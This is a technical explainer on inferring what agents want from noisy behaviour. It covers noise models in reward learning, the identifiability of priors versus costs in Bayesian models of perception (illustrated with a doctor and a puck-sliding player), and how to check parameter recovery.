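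Noise reveals the relative sizes of reward differences even when their absolute scale is unknown. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this matters. An agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble that wins a prize or loses 10 with equal chances. A person compares the possible outcomes in pairs and always prefers the one with the higher reward. They rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10, so this ranking cannot show which action is best.

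Now suppose the person compares the outcomes with a softmax at temperature 10. They prefer playing safe to losing 73 per cent of the time. They prefer winning to playing safe 75 per cent of the time if the prize is 11, and 71 per cent if it is 9. The gamble is worth taking if they choose winning over playing safe more often than they choose playing safe over losing, and the researcher can tell this without knowing the temperature. But it would take about 4,000 comparisons of each kind to see a difference of two percentage points clearly.

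Preferences can reveal sizes without noise when the decision itself involves chance. Knox and colleagues also consider a person who judges the decision instead of the outcome, and so prefers an unlucky gamble to playing safe whenever the gamble was the better bet. These preferences reveal whether the prize is above 10 even if the person never wavers.

### Hard cases reveal more than easy ones

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) develops this idea for decisions with two options. Its running example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient has a loss of c, failing to treat a heart attack has a loss of 1 − c, and correct decisions have no loss. Any set of four losses reduces to this form as long as a correct decision is always better than a wrong one, so c is the only number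 to find.

Let q be the probability, given the symptoms and tests, that the patient is having a heart attack. Treating has an expected loss of c(1 − q), and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − c)q. Treating is therefore at least as good when c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q, which simplifies to q ≥ c, so the doctor's values set the threshold for treatment. With c = 0.2, missing a heart attack is four times as bad as treating someone needlessly, and the doctor treats anyone whose risk is at least 20 per cent.

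A researcher who knows each patient's q can estimate c by finding where the decisions switch. If the doctor sends home a patient whose q is 0.17 and treats one whose q is 0.24, c lies between the two. But if every patient's q is exactly 0 or 1, the doctor treats the sick and sends home the healthy whatever c is. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can then estimate c reliably. For any method, there is some c that it misses by a given margin at least half the time, however many decisions the researcher observes.

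They also give the number of decisions that is enough to find c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

m ≥ log(2/δ)/(p_c ε)

Here p_c is roughly the density of patients whose q lies near the threshold. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that p_c = 1, about 185 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence. If only a tenth as many patients have q near the threshold, about 1,845 are needed. A matching lower bound shows that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

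This doctor applies the threshold with perfect consistency, so doubling the number of decisions halves the margin of error. For the softmax chooser, halving the error takes four times as many choices. The doctor's decisions are informative because the patients' conditions vary by chance, even though the doctor's behaviour does not.

Real doctors also make mistakes, and Laidlaw and Russell argue that uncertain cases allow more realistic models of those mistakes. When the right answer is obvious, as with a clear heart attack, a doctor can err only at random or every time, and neither is plausible. In uncertain cases, a rushed doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the researcher knows this, they can compute the probability of a heart attack from those two measurements alone and find the doctor's threshold on that scale with the same number of decisions.

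If the researcher does not know which measurements the doctor uses, they may still recover c exactly in the limit, but the possible ways of erring must satisfy a technical smoothness condition. Laidlaw and Russell give a case that violates the condition and in which c cannot be found. When the condition holds, the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε².

The approach requires the researcher to know how symptoms relate to heart attacks. Laidlaw and Russell note that researchers rarely know this in practice, though statisticians can estimate the relation. They also assume that the doctor minimises expected loss, which people often fail to do. The doctor must also share the researcher's probabilities. A doctor with c = 0.2 who overestimates every risk by a third would start treating at a true risk of 15 per cent, and the researcher would conclude that c = 0.15.

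### What the wrong kind of noise costs

Skalse and Abate prove that, for both softmax models, assuming the wrong temperature only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. They also prove that, with these models, any other error in the assumed behaviour can make the ranking wrong. If the researcher needs only the best policy, the Boltzmann-rational model still finds it as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. The model of a perfectly optimal agent tolerates no error in the assumed behaviour.

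The clumsy puck player shows the difference between a wrong temperature and a wrong kind of noise. If a researcher models this player's slides as softmax choices under the puck's cost, they will infer β = 0.9 from the average slide, whatever temperature they assume. Adjusting the temperature can account for the scatter in the slides, but it can't correct the mistaken assumption that clumsiness doesn't affect the best aim.

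Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, measured the effect of such a mistake in a simulated task where a one-joint arm moves a hand to a target. The objective weights the hand's final speed, its final acceleration and the effort throughout the movement. As physiologists have found in people, the noise in the muscles grows with the strength of the command, and the noise in perception grows with the size of the signal. A separate equation adds the experimenter's measurement noise where needed. The researcher sees only the movement and has to infer the agent's beliefs about its own position along the way.

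Schultheis and colleagues simulated 100 movements for each set of weights and then tried to recover the weights. They report the typical error on a logarithmic scale, as the root of the mean squared error:

| Noise assumed in the fit | Error in the recovered weights |
|---|---|
| Grows with the signal, as in the simulation | 0.027 |
| Constant, at the average level of the simulated noise | 0.702 |
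| Constant, ignoring the part that grows with the signal | 1.766 |

If the logarithms are natural, the errors correspond to about 3 per cent, a factor of 2 and a factor of almost 6. The middle row is a generous comparison because it uses the true average noise level, which a researcher with real data would not know.

Such tests on simulated data show how much error a wrong noise model causes when the right one is available, but not whether the right one is available for real people. Schultheis and colleagues took the dynamics and the noise levels as given and estimated only the costs, so 0.027 applies to a researcher who already knows how noisy the arm is. When they applied the method to a monkey's reaching movements, simulations with the fitted weights closely resembled the real movements, but nobody knows the monkey's true weights. The method is limited to linear dynamics and squared costs,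 and they expect that a unique answer would be hard to find with more parameters.

### A detour towards the light

Perceptual noise can distort the weights and also lead an observer to infer a desire that the agent does not have. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, by Straub, Schultheis and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that has to reach a target with little effort in a partly lit room. The agent sees its own position only roughly, and its view gets worse in proportion to its horizontal distance from a lamp. It therefore goes to the lamp first to work out its own position, then heads for the target.

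An onlooker might conclude that the agent likes the light. To test whether the movements can reveal the real reason, Straub and colleagues added a term to the cost function equal to c times the squared horizontal distance from the lamp, summed over the walk. A positive c describes an agent that wants to be near the light for its own sake. They simulated 100 walks by an agent with c = 0 and a perceptual noise of 0.2, then estimated the target, c and the noise.

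A model that includes the agent's uncertainty about its position gave estimates close to the true values and explained the detour by the agent's poor sight. The comparison method, which is representative of earlier ones, treats variable behaviour as noise in choice and assumes that the agent sees perfectly. It also identified the target, but an agent with perfect sight does not need a lamp, so the method could explain the detour only as a preference for that side of the room. Predictions based on that preference would be wrong with the lights on, when the agent would go straight to the target.

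To compare the two methods on other tasks, Straub and colleagues drew 100 sets of parameters for each of four tasks, simulated 50 movements per set and checked the estimates against the true values. The table gives the median error as a fraction of the true value, for the versions of the tasks in which the agent sees imperfectly.

| Task | Model with imperfect sight | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
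| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

These figures combine two cost weights and two noise levels, so some of the comparison method's error reflects its poor estimates of the noise. This includes noise in the agent's observations, which the method does not represent. The method also had to use reconstructed control signals, because an outside observer cannot see the commands a brain sends to the muscles. But it still estimated the noise badly when Straub and colleagues supplied the true signals.

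Their own method has limits too, because it approximates curved dynamics by straight lines and the agent's beliefs by bell curves. Straub and colleagues expect inaccurate results when a belief has two peaks, as when an agent thinks that it is either in the kitchen or in the bedroom. The method also needs a formula for the dynamics and the noise, and with many parameters several answers may fit equally well. The test favours their method over the comparison method, because the data came from agents built on the same approximations that theirs uses. The error of 0.41 on the pole task shows that even a model of the right kind can leave much uncertainty.

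### Telling a preference from a mistake

The lamp example has a tidy solution because the list of possible explanations includes the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can learn nothing about the objective from behaviour if we make no assumptions about how a person turns wishes into actions.

They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and blind spots. The observer sees only the behaviour. Any reward fits any behaviour, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. This holds even for an observer who can already predict everything the person will do. Moving the walls in Amin and Singh's maze could settle which square the agent wanted, but it would not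 help here, because the rival explanations predict the same behaviour in every maze.

The obvious answer is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Take a player who always slides the puck nine tenths of the way. Three degenerate explanations are very short:

- The player wants nothing and slides the puck nine tenths of the way regardless.
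- The player gets a reward for doing exactly what they do and always takes the largest immediate reward.
- The player gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do and always takes the worst option.

None of the degenerate explanations can be much longer than the shortest description of the behaviour, since each adds only a few symbols to it. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour. The degenerate explanations are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible explanation, such as one in which the player dislikes effort a little and also underestimates long distances, has to specify which part of the shortfall is a preference and which part is a mistake. The behaviour does not contain that information, so including it makes the program longer.

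The program for the habit is only a few symbols longer than the program with the goal, even though a goal is often the shortest way to describe what someone does. "Get to the station quickly" is much shorter than a list of turns, but the program for the habit can use that goal internally to work out the turns, and then output that the traveller has no wishes.

The most troubling rival to any sensible pair of planner and reward is a pair of similar length with the opposite reward and a planner that minimises it. When we conclude from a 73 per cent share that someone prefers A by one temperature unit, we assume that people pick what they like more often than what they dislike. Someone who did the opposite would produce the same record while preferring B by one unit.

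The argument about simplicity is weaker than the proof that any reward fits, because the length of a program depends on the computer language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their claim is false in some languages. They rely on the idea of a reasonable language, which has no generally accepted definition. But anyone using simplicity to pick out the right explanation would have to find a language that favours it, and choosing that language would itself bring in an assumption about what people want.

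Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we can infer preferences, but only with what they call normative assumptions, which cannot come from the behaviour alone. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor prefers correct decisions to wrong ones, which rules out both the reversed explanation and the explanation that the doctor wants nothing. They also assume that the doctor makes the best use of whatever information they attend to. These assumptions are enough to recover c even from a doctor who ignores half the evidence.

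A weaker assumption is that people do not fall too far short of what they want. Suppose patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a doctor treats everyone whose risk is above 0.3. If we assume only that the doctor's average loss exceeds the lowest possible by at most 0.005, the threshold may differ from c by up to 0.1, so c lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Watching the doctor for longer will not narrow this range. Laidlaw and Russell prove that this assumption alone cannot identify c exactly, even with unlimited data.

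Observing several imperfect people can narrow down the objective more than observing one, even if none of them is good, provided that they err differently. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set a limit on how far each person falls short of optimal behaviour, find the rewards that respect that limit, and keep only those that fit everyone. Suppose a colleague with the same values and the same limit treats everyone above 15 per cent. Then c must lie between 0.05 and 0.25 for that doctor, and only the range from 0.2 to 0.25 fits both doctors.

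Kim and colleagues prove that the set of remaining rewards never grows as they add demonstrators, and they give conditions under which it shrinks to the rewards that make the best behaviour optimal. They also construct cases in which a maximum-entropy method and a method based on ranking the demonstrators stay wrong by a fixed amount, while the error of their own method can be made as small as one likes.

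The method is reliable only if the stated limits on error are true. Suppose both doctors have c = 0.3, so that the colleague who treats at 15 per cent falls short by more than we allowed. The method still returns the range from 0.2 to 0.25, which excludes the true value, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. If the colleague had treated at 5 per cent, the two ranges would not have overlapped, and we would have known that something was wrong. Limits on error also do not rule out a reward that is the same for every action, so Kim and colleagues have to add further rules to exclude it.

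A more ambitious approach is to learn the planner as well as the reward. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's planning from data in a separate step and ran into significant practical difficulties. They also report that Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong models of people's biases can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the models improve.

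Some assumptions in a noise model are easier to check than others. A researcher can see whether the scatter grows with distance by having the player slide the puck to near and far targets, and can test the player's eyesight with a separate task. But further slides can't show whether the player wants to hit the target or is trying to miss it and failing. Most of us would judge this without hesitation, and Armstrong and Mindermann regard people's broad agreement in such judgements as evidence that they share the necessary assumptions.

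## Separate what a person wants from what they believe

Even if the puck player is trying to hit the target and we have the right model of the noise, we can still mistake the player's beliefs for desires. In the same way, the doctor who overestimates every risk seems to mind missing a heart attack more than they really do. Someone who carries an umbrella on a clear morning may hate getting wet or may have heard a forecast of rain.

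### Only the product matters

Suppose the player glimpses a target in poor light and can tell only that it is either 2 or 4 metres away. One player has found near targets twice as common as far ones. A second thinks both are equally common, but that a near target is twice as likely to give a glimpse like this one. A third thinks both are equally common and equally likely to give this glimpse, but minds a miss at the near target twice as much. If all three judge a miss by the square of its distance, each slides the puck the distance r that minimises 2(r − 2)² + (r − 4)², which is 2.67 metres.

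Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, give the general argument. After a sensory measurement m, the best response is the r that minimises

prior(s) × likelihood(m|s) × cost(r, s), summed over every possible distance s

The likelihood is how probable the agent thinks the measurement m would be if the true distance were s. We can multiply the prior by any positive function φ₁(s), the likelihood by φ₂(s) and the cost by φ₃(s) without changing the best r, as long as φ₁φ₂φ₃ equals the same constant at every distance, because this only multiplies the whole sum by that constant. This holds for every measurement, so we can't distinguish the original agent from the altered one, however many slides we observe.

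If the puck player sees perfectly, we can multiply their cost by a different number at each target without changing the best slide. If the player sees poorly, these multipliers do change the best slide, but a change in the player's beliefs can cancel the effect.

Acerbi and colleagues list three kinds of constraint that remove the ambiguity. The first comes from theory. If the likelihood comes from a proper noise model, for example, the probabilities of all possible measurements add up to 1 at each distance, which rules out φ₂. The second comes from the experiment's design, as when the experimenter pays for accuracy and assumes the player adopts the payment as their cost. The third comes from further measurements in a separate experiment or under other conditions. Without the second or third kind, a change in the cost can still offset a change in the prior.

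### The puck player's rule

Straub and colleagues use a model of the puck player that lets us work out this trade exactly. People's errors in judging a distance grow roughly in proportion to it (Weber's law), so the errors are about the same size at every distance when measured in logarithms. In the model, ln m, the logarithm of the sensed distance, follows a bell curve centred on ln s with standard deviation σ, so σ = 0.2 means errors of about 20 per cent. The player's prior for ln s is also a bell curve, centred on ln μ₀ with standard deviation σ₀.

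Combining the two gives a belief centred on a weighted average, w ln μ₀ + (1 − w) ln m, where

w = σ²/(σ² + σ₀²)

The weight w is how much the player relies on the prior. It is larger when the player's eyesight is poor (large σ) or their expectations are firm (small σ₀), and it is zero when their sight is perfect.

The player then chooses an aim a. With the cost β(s − r)² + (1 − β)r², minimising the average cost gives

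ln a = ln β + w ln μ₀ + (1 − w) ln m + wσ₀²/2 − 3σᵣ²/2

where σᵣ is the size of the player's motor noise, also on the logarithmic scale. The term ln β is the concern for effort, which shortens every slide by the same proportion. The last two terms correct for noise. The average of a bell curve in logarithms lies somewhat above its centre, which lengthens the aim, while clumsiness shortens it.

For a player with β = 0.9, μ₀ = 1.5 metres, σ and σ₀ both 0.2, and σᵣ = 0.1, w is one half and the two corrections almost cancel. If the target looks 4 metres away, the player aims at about 2.2 metres. Effort alone would shorten the aim only to 3.6 metres, and the rest of the shortfall comes from expecting a nearer target. If the target looks 1 metre away, the player aims at about 1.1 metres, because the prior lengthens the aim by more than effort shortens it.

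### Three numbers for five unknowns

The researcher sees s and r, not m or a. Replacing m by s plus its error, and a by r plus its error, makes ln r scatter in a bell curve around a straight line in ln s. Three numbers describe such data completely:

| What the slides give | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| Slope of the line | 1 − w |
| Intercept of the line | ln β + w ln μ₀ + wσ₀²/2 − 3σᵣ²/2 |
| Variance around the line | (1 − w)²σ² + σᵣ² |

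The model has five unknowns (β, μ₀, σ₀, σ and σᵣ), but the slides give only three numbers. A million slides would make those numbers more precise but would not add a fourth, so the model is structurally non-identifiable.

The slope does give the ratio σ₀/σ, since w depends on nothing else. Straub and colleagues could recover only this ratio in their simulations, not the two values. In our example, someone with σ and σ₀ both at 0.1 has the same slope. If their motor noise is 0.13 instead of 0.1 and their prior is centred on 1.56 metres instead of 1.5, they also have the same intercept and variance. This person sees twice as well and moves less precisely, but slides the puck in exactly the same way. Acerbi and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simulated task where people reproduce a time interval. In the basic version of the experiment, the estimates of sensory and motor noise were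 negatively correlated and disagreed with the true values.

Straub and colleagues dealt with this by fixing σ at its true value, which corresponds to testing a real participant's eyesight beforehand. Once σ is known, the slope gives σ₀ and the variance gives σᵣ. The other two of the five unknowns, β and μ₀, can't be separated, because the intercept gives only the sum ln β + w ln μ₀.

With w at one half, the following players are therefore identical in every respect that slides could show:

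| β | μ₀ (metres) | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.22 | Ignores effort, expects near targets |
| 0.9 | 1.50 | Minds effort a little, expects somewhat farther targets |
| 0.8 | 1.90 | Minds effort more, expects still farther targets |

In each row, β√μ₀ is 1.10. The rows are points on a ridge, a curve in parameter space along which the fit stays equally good. The researcher's prior can limit the ridge's length but cannot determine where on it the player is. If we allow β from 0.5 to 1, the ridge runs from μ₀ = 1.2 to μ₀ = 4.9 metres, which is almost the whole range of targets in the experiment, so we would learn almost nothing about what the player expects.

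If we assume that the player expects what the experiment really delivers, we can misjudge what they want. For example, if we set μ₀ at 1.5 but the player expects 1.9, we infer β = 0.9 instead of 0.8, which halves our estimate of their concern for effort.

How much this matters depends on w. Doubling μ₀ along the ridge lowers β by 29 per cent when w is 0.5 but by only 7 per cent when w is 0.1. If a player sees well, a researcher can therefore estimate β fairly precisely even if they know little about the player's prior. Because the shape of the ridge depends on w, recording slides at two levels of sensory noise can separate β from μ₀.

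A second ambiguity remains even then. Earlier we divided the puck's cost by s² to model a player who judges misses in proportion to the distance. By Acerbi and colleagues' argument, multiplying the player's prior by s² cancels that change exactly. For a prior of width 0.2, this moves the centre from 1.50 to 1.62 metres and leaves the width unchanged. So a player who judges misses in metres and expects 1.50 behaves just like one who judges them in proportion to the distance and expects 1.62, in any lighting.

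### Fear of overshooting

A change in the prior can also offset a change in how much a player dislikes overshooting. In one simulation, Straub and colleagues weight squared misses more heavily beyond the target than short of it. A parameter α sets the asymmetry, and at α = 0.5 both sides count equally. The simulated player had α = 0.29 and a prior centred on 4.47 metres.

The posterior inferred from the simulated slides contained the true parameter values, but α and μ₀ were strongly correlated in it. The slides were consistent with either a player who avoided overshoots or one who minded them less and expected nearer targets.

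This follows from the puck's formula. Doubling every distance makes this cost four times as large whatever α is, so the best aim must be a fixed multiple of the distance at the centre of the player's belief. α affects only that multiple, so it appears in the intercept, as β did.

Straub and colleagues then repeated the exercise on 100 simulated datasets with a range of true values. Fixing either α or μ₀ at its true value made the estimate of the other more accurate and left estimates of the remaining parameters about as accurate as before. A similar test with the effort cost gave the same result. In the paper's main example, β was 0.72, μ₀ was 2.95 metres and w was about 0.35, so by our formula a player who ignored effort and expected targets at 1.16 metres would have produced the same slides. Fixing one parameter at a wrong value would therefore give a researcher a precise but wrong estimate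 of the other.

Real participants differ in how much this matters. One person threw bean bags at targets between 0.9 and 3.4 metres away, overshooting the near targets and undershooting the far ones. The estimated centres of this person's prior were close to 2.15 metres, the true average. Another person reproduced set forces quite accurately, and the estimates of μ₀ for that person differed greatly between cost functions. This may be because an accurate person probably has a small w, and in the formula a small w means that a small change in the intercept requires a large change in μ₀. At w = 0.1, two cost functions whose best aims differ by 5 per cent imply priors whose centres differ by 63 per cent.

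*People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* (Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, 2026) applied the method to a variety of published experiments. Squared error was never the best description. The best-fitting cost function was always asymmetric and usually included a cost of effort. In most tasks, people's priors matched the real distribution of targets well, and people usually relied more on their senses than on their priors. The match gives some support to fixing μ₀ at the true centre of the targets, but this support is partly circular because the priors are themselves estimated from behaviour. Where an experiment has only one level of sensory noise, the assumed cost may determine where the estimated prior lies on the ridge, so the prior may appear accurate only because of that assumption.

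### Does the player have separate beliefs and desires?

So far we have assumed that the player has a prior and a cost, and that only the researcher has trouble telling them apart. A player might instead have learned by trial and error how long to press the button for each apparent distance, without knowing which targets are common or how much a miss matters.

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, used the ambiguity to test this. They call two pairs of prior and cost metamers if both have the same best policy, borrowing a word for colours that differ physically but look the same. Their experiments switched people from one pair to its metamer and examined whether the switch affected their behaviour.

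Rows two and three of the table above show how such a switch could work with the puck if the experimenter controls both the targets and the charge for effort. The player first practises with targets centred on 1.5 metres and a charge that makes β 0.9. The experimenter then moves the centre to 1.9 metres, with the same spread, and raises the charge so that β is 0.8. The old way of playing is still the best, so someone who merely learned a rule has no reason to change it. Someone who tracks targets and charges separately has to relearn both, and is unlikely to do so at the same speed. If they notice the farther targets first, their slides should become about 12 per cent longer for a while and then shrink back.

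Sohn and Jazayeri used two tasks that researchers had traditionally explained with Bayesian models. In interval timing, people judge and reproduce durations. In visuomotor rotation, the display rotates the visible movement away from the hand's real movement, and people have to compensate. The results supported separate models of priors and costs in the timing task but not in the rotation task. On this reading, the results differed because people learned an internal model of the durations and their costs in the timing task, but adjusted their movements by outcome in the rotation task.

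For a timing participant, one point on the ridge is the right one, and a better-designed experiment could find it. But a rotation participant who has learned only a policy may not have a particular prior and cost behind their behaviour. A Bayesian model could still summarise what this person does, but its prior would be a poor guide to what they would do after the costs changed.

### When behaviour can settle all three

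Wei and Hahn (2024), in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, report that beliefs and desires can in principle be identified together under broad conditions, without prior knowledge of the agent's beliefs or senses, although the argument of Acerbi and colleagues seems to rule this out. The full theorems are in Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*.

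The analysis covers tasks in which a person reports a quantity, such as the tilt of a bar. The senses transform the true value by some smooth curve and add bell-shaped noise. The prior can have any smooth shape. The penalty for an error is its size raised to a power p, so p = 2 is squared error and p = 1 is absolute error. As p approaches 0, the person's report approaches the most probable value.

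Their first theorem shows how to recover the precision of a person's senses from their reports. Without motor noise, the report rises with the internal measurement, whatever the person believes (the prior) or wants (the cost). If we compare reports of two slightly different tilts, the larger report therefore comes from the larger measurement. How often the larger tilt gets the larger report shows how precisely the person senses tilts in that region.

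The second theorem recovers the prior if p is known and the noise is small. For squared error, the average error in the report is approximately

(1/J) × (slope of the log prior) + (slope of 1/J)

where J is the Fisher information about the stimulus, a measure of sensory precision. People's reports shift towards values they consider more common, and they shift more where their senses are less precise. Since the first theorem gives J, the errors reveal the slope of the prior at every value and hence its whole shape.

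If p is unknown and there is only one small level of noise, the ambiguity returns. An observer with power p₁ and a given prior is indistinguishable from an observer with power p₂ whose prior is the first observer's multiplied by J^((p₂ − p₁)/4). Suppose a person's senses carry four times as much information about vertical bars as about slanted ones. A researcher who assumes p = 4 when the truth is p = 2 will overestimate, by a factor of two, how strongly the person expects vertical bars relative to slanted ones. In a simulation with 10,000 trials, fits with the wrong powers explained the data as well as the fit with the right power, but their priors put too much or too little weight on vertical and horizontal bars. If J is the same everywhere, the factor is constant, so the prior can be recovered even though p cannot.

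The third theorem concerns behaviour recorded at two different small levels of sensory noise, which the researcher need not know. The prior, the sensory curve and the power p are then all identifiable, except in a set of models with volume zero. If a prior and a sensory curve were drawn at random, independently of each other, the probability of getting an exception would be zero. The result still holds with symmetric motor noise of constant size.

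The theorems do not contradict Acerbi and colleagues, because the assumptions rule out their multipliers. The cost depends only on the size of the error, so an error at 4 metres has the same cost as an equal error at 1 metre, and φ₃ has to be constant. The likelihood comes from a proper noise model, which fixes φ₂. Only a change in p can then compensate for a change in the prior. If φ₃ is allowed to vary, because people may judge equal errors differently at different distances, the prior is again undetermined.

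The theorems also assume that the person combines beliefs and sensory evidence in the Bayesian way, and that changing the noise doesn't change the shape of the sensory curve, although simulations suggest that some departures from the second assumption are harmless. They also assume that we know the distribution of reports exactly, which takes many trials.

Hahn and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people saw tilted patterns for between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds. With 2,000 trials at a single duration, the log-likelihoods of the best- and worst-fitting powers generally differed by less than 5. With 2,000 trials split between two durations, the difference could exceed 20 if the durations differed enough in how well people could see the patterns. Across all 9,936 trials, the best fit combined a high power such as 8, which barely penalizes small errors, with a nearly uniform prior,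 which matched the tilts used in the experiment.

### The puck as an exception

The puck player belongs to the exceptional set. Hahn and colleagues show that a bell-shaped prior in logarithms combined with Weber's law leaves the prior and the power p entangled at any number of noise levels. For a player without concern for effort or motor noise, the puck's formula lets us see why. Depending on the cost, the intercept of the line is

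- w(ln μ₀ + σ₀²/2) for squared error
- w ln μ₀ for absolute error
- w(ln μ₀ − σ₀²) for reporting the most probable distance

Dimming the light changes w, but w multiplies the whole bracket, so this can't separate p from μ₀. With a prior width of 0.2, squared error with μ₀ = 1.50 metres, absolute error with μ₀ = 1.53 and the most probable distance with μ₀ = 1.59 give identical slides in any light. These possible beliefs differ by only 9 centimetres, but the slides don't determine the shape of the cost.

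Effort enters the puck's rule differently, because ln β stands outside the bracket and w does not multiply it. That is why Straub and colleagues could separate effort from the prior with two noise levels once they had assumed squared error. Motor noise also stands outside the bracket, and it gives a little information about p. A player who allows for their own motor noise aims short by σᵣ² under absolute error and by 1.5σᵣ² under squared error. But with σᵣ = 0.15 the two aims differ by about 1 per cent, which a small concern for effort would hide.

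Hahn and colleagues found the same difficulty in data on reproducing time intervals, where Weber's law also holds. Models with different powers fitted almost equally well, and simulating the task at four noise levels did not help distinguish them. They then simulated a person who had first adapted to durations clustered around two values, so the prior was no longer a single bell curve. This took the model out of the exceptional set and made the power identifiable. Nobody has yet run this version with people.

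The theorems do not cover asymmetric costs, which Hahn and colleagues regard as a possible further difficulty. Niehues and colleagues found that asymmetric costs fit best in every dataset they examined, so the guarantee does not extend to the objectives that people most plausibly have in such tasks.

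## Check whether the parameters can be recovered

We used a formula for the best aim to find the puck player's ridge. Few behaviour models have such a formula, so researchers usually look for ridges with a parameter recovery test. They choose parameters for an invented agent, simulate its behaviour, and check whether their fitting method returns the values they chose.

The test is worth running even when a proof of identifiability exists, because a proof assumes perfect data and arithmetic. *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs* (2026) studies crowds of agents who each respond to the crowd as a whole, and proves that their behaviour determines several quantities built from their costs. In simulations, however, calculating these quantities directly from the equations was unstable, because inverting matrices and estimating rates of change from small differences amplified tiny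 errors. Fitting whole trajectories instead avoided the problem.

### The procedure

1. Choose a value for every unknown parameter.
2. Simulate the experiment with those values, using the real targets and the real number of trials.
3. Fit the model to the simulated data, leaving free every parameter that will be free in the real fit.
4. Compare the estimates with the values you chose.
5. Repeat many times with other values, across the plausible range.
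6. Fit the real data, and look at how the likelihood or posterior falls off around the estimate.

The third step is easy to get wrong. If we give the program the puck player's expectations, it will recover the weight β very well, but that doesn't show it can recover β in an experiment where we don't know those expectations.

For the range in step 5, *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* recommends the parameter values fitted to real participants, or those in published studies. For a new model, the researcher should simulate as wide a range as possible. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, a study of how a brain region affects choices, follows this advice closely. Its simulated subjects have the parameters estimated from the real subjects and face the same reward schedules for the same number of trials.

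The range matters because a parameter may be recoverable in only part of it. *Ten simple rules* describes 1,000 simulated learners, each choosing 1,000 times between two slot machines that pay out 20 and 80 per cent of the time. The model has a learning rate and a parameter for how consistently the learner picks the better machine (the inverse of the temperature). Recovery of the consistency parameter was best for values between 1 and 10. Far above that, the learner picks the better machine almost every time, so a further increase hardly changes the behaviour.

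### Comparing the estimates with the truth

Researchers often report the result as a correlation between true and recovered values. *How the self-concept structures social role learning*, for example, reports correlations of 0.948 and 0.996 for two parameters over 200 simulated datasets. Such figures are hard to interpret on their own because they depend on how widely the true values vary. If a method estimates β with a typical error of 0.05, the correlation is about 0.94 when the simulated players' values of β are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, but only 0.5 when they are spread evenly from 0.85 to 0.95. A method whose estimates are always 20 per cent too low would still have a perfect correlation. A scatter plot of recovered against true values shows both problems, and the typical error in the parameter's own units is more useful than the correlation.

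We should also plot the recovered parameters against each other. If the true values were unrelated but the estimates are related, the parameters are trading off. For the puck player, the estimates of β and μ₀ (the centre of the player's prior) would fall along a curve.

The starting point of the fit can hide this. Take a simulated player with β = 0.9 and μ₀ = 1.5 metres, who relies equally on the prior and on sight. The ridge then contains every pair for which β√μ₀ is 1.10. A simple fitting program starts from a guess and climbs the likelihood until it reaches a maximum. If we start it at the true values, it is already on the ridge and returns roughly what we gave it, so the parameters appear to have been recovered. If we start it at β = 0.6 and μ₀ = 3, and it climbs straight uphill on a logarithmic scale, it stops at about 0.63 and 3.07, which fit equally well. A researcher who starts each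 fit from many random points will see the estimates of β scatter while the likelihood stays the same.

### Four views of the same fit

For real data we have no true values to compare with, so we have to examine the fit itself. Suppose we observe 90 slides by a player with β = 0.9, μ₀ = 1.5, sensory noise σ = 0.2, prior width σ₀ = 0.2 and movement noise σᵣ = 0.15. Straub and colleagues used these values in one of their simulations.

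The figures below are hand calculations. They treat the slope of the line and the scatter around it as known and assume that the slides match the model's average prediction, so only β and μ₀ are left to estimate. The scatter is √(0.25 × 0.04 + 0.0225) = 0.18 on the logarithmic scale. Averaging over 90 slides determines ln β + ½ ln μ₀ to within 0.18/√90 = 0.019, and the data contain no other information about the two parameters.

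| View | What we do with μ₀ | What we see |
|---|---|---|
| Slice | Hold it at 1.5 | A sharp peak at β = 0.90 ± 0.02 |
| Profile | Refit it at each value of β | A flat line from β = 0.5 to 1, with μ₀ running from 4.86 to 1.22 |
| Marginal | Average over all its possible values | A curve whose shape depends on the researcher's prior |
| Joint contour | Give it its own axis | A thin curved band |

The slice is the most misleading of the four. Its narrow peak shows how precisely we could measure β if we already knew μ₀, not how precisely we can measure it when μ₀ is unknown. Holding μ₀ at 1.9 instead gives an equally sharp peak at β = 0.80. A slice through a simulated dataset looks especially convincing because we naturally hold the other parameters at their true values, which puts the peak in the right place.

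In the profile, a change in μ₀ offsets each change in β, so the fit never gets worse and the line is flat. This means β could be anything in the range we allowed.

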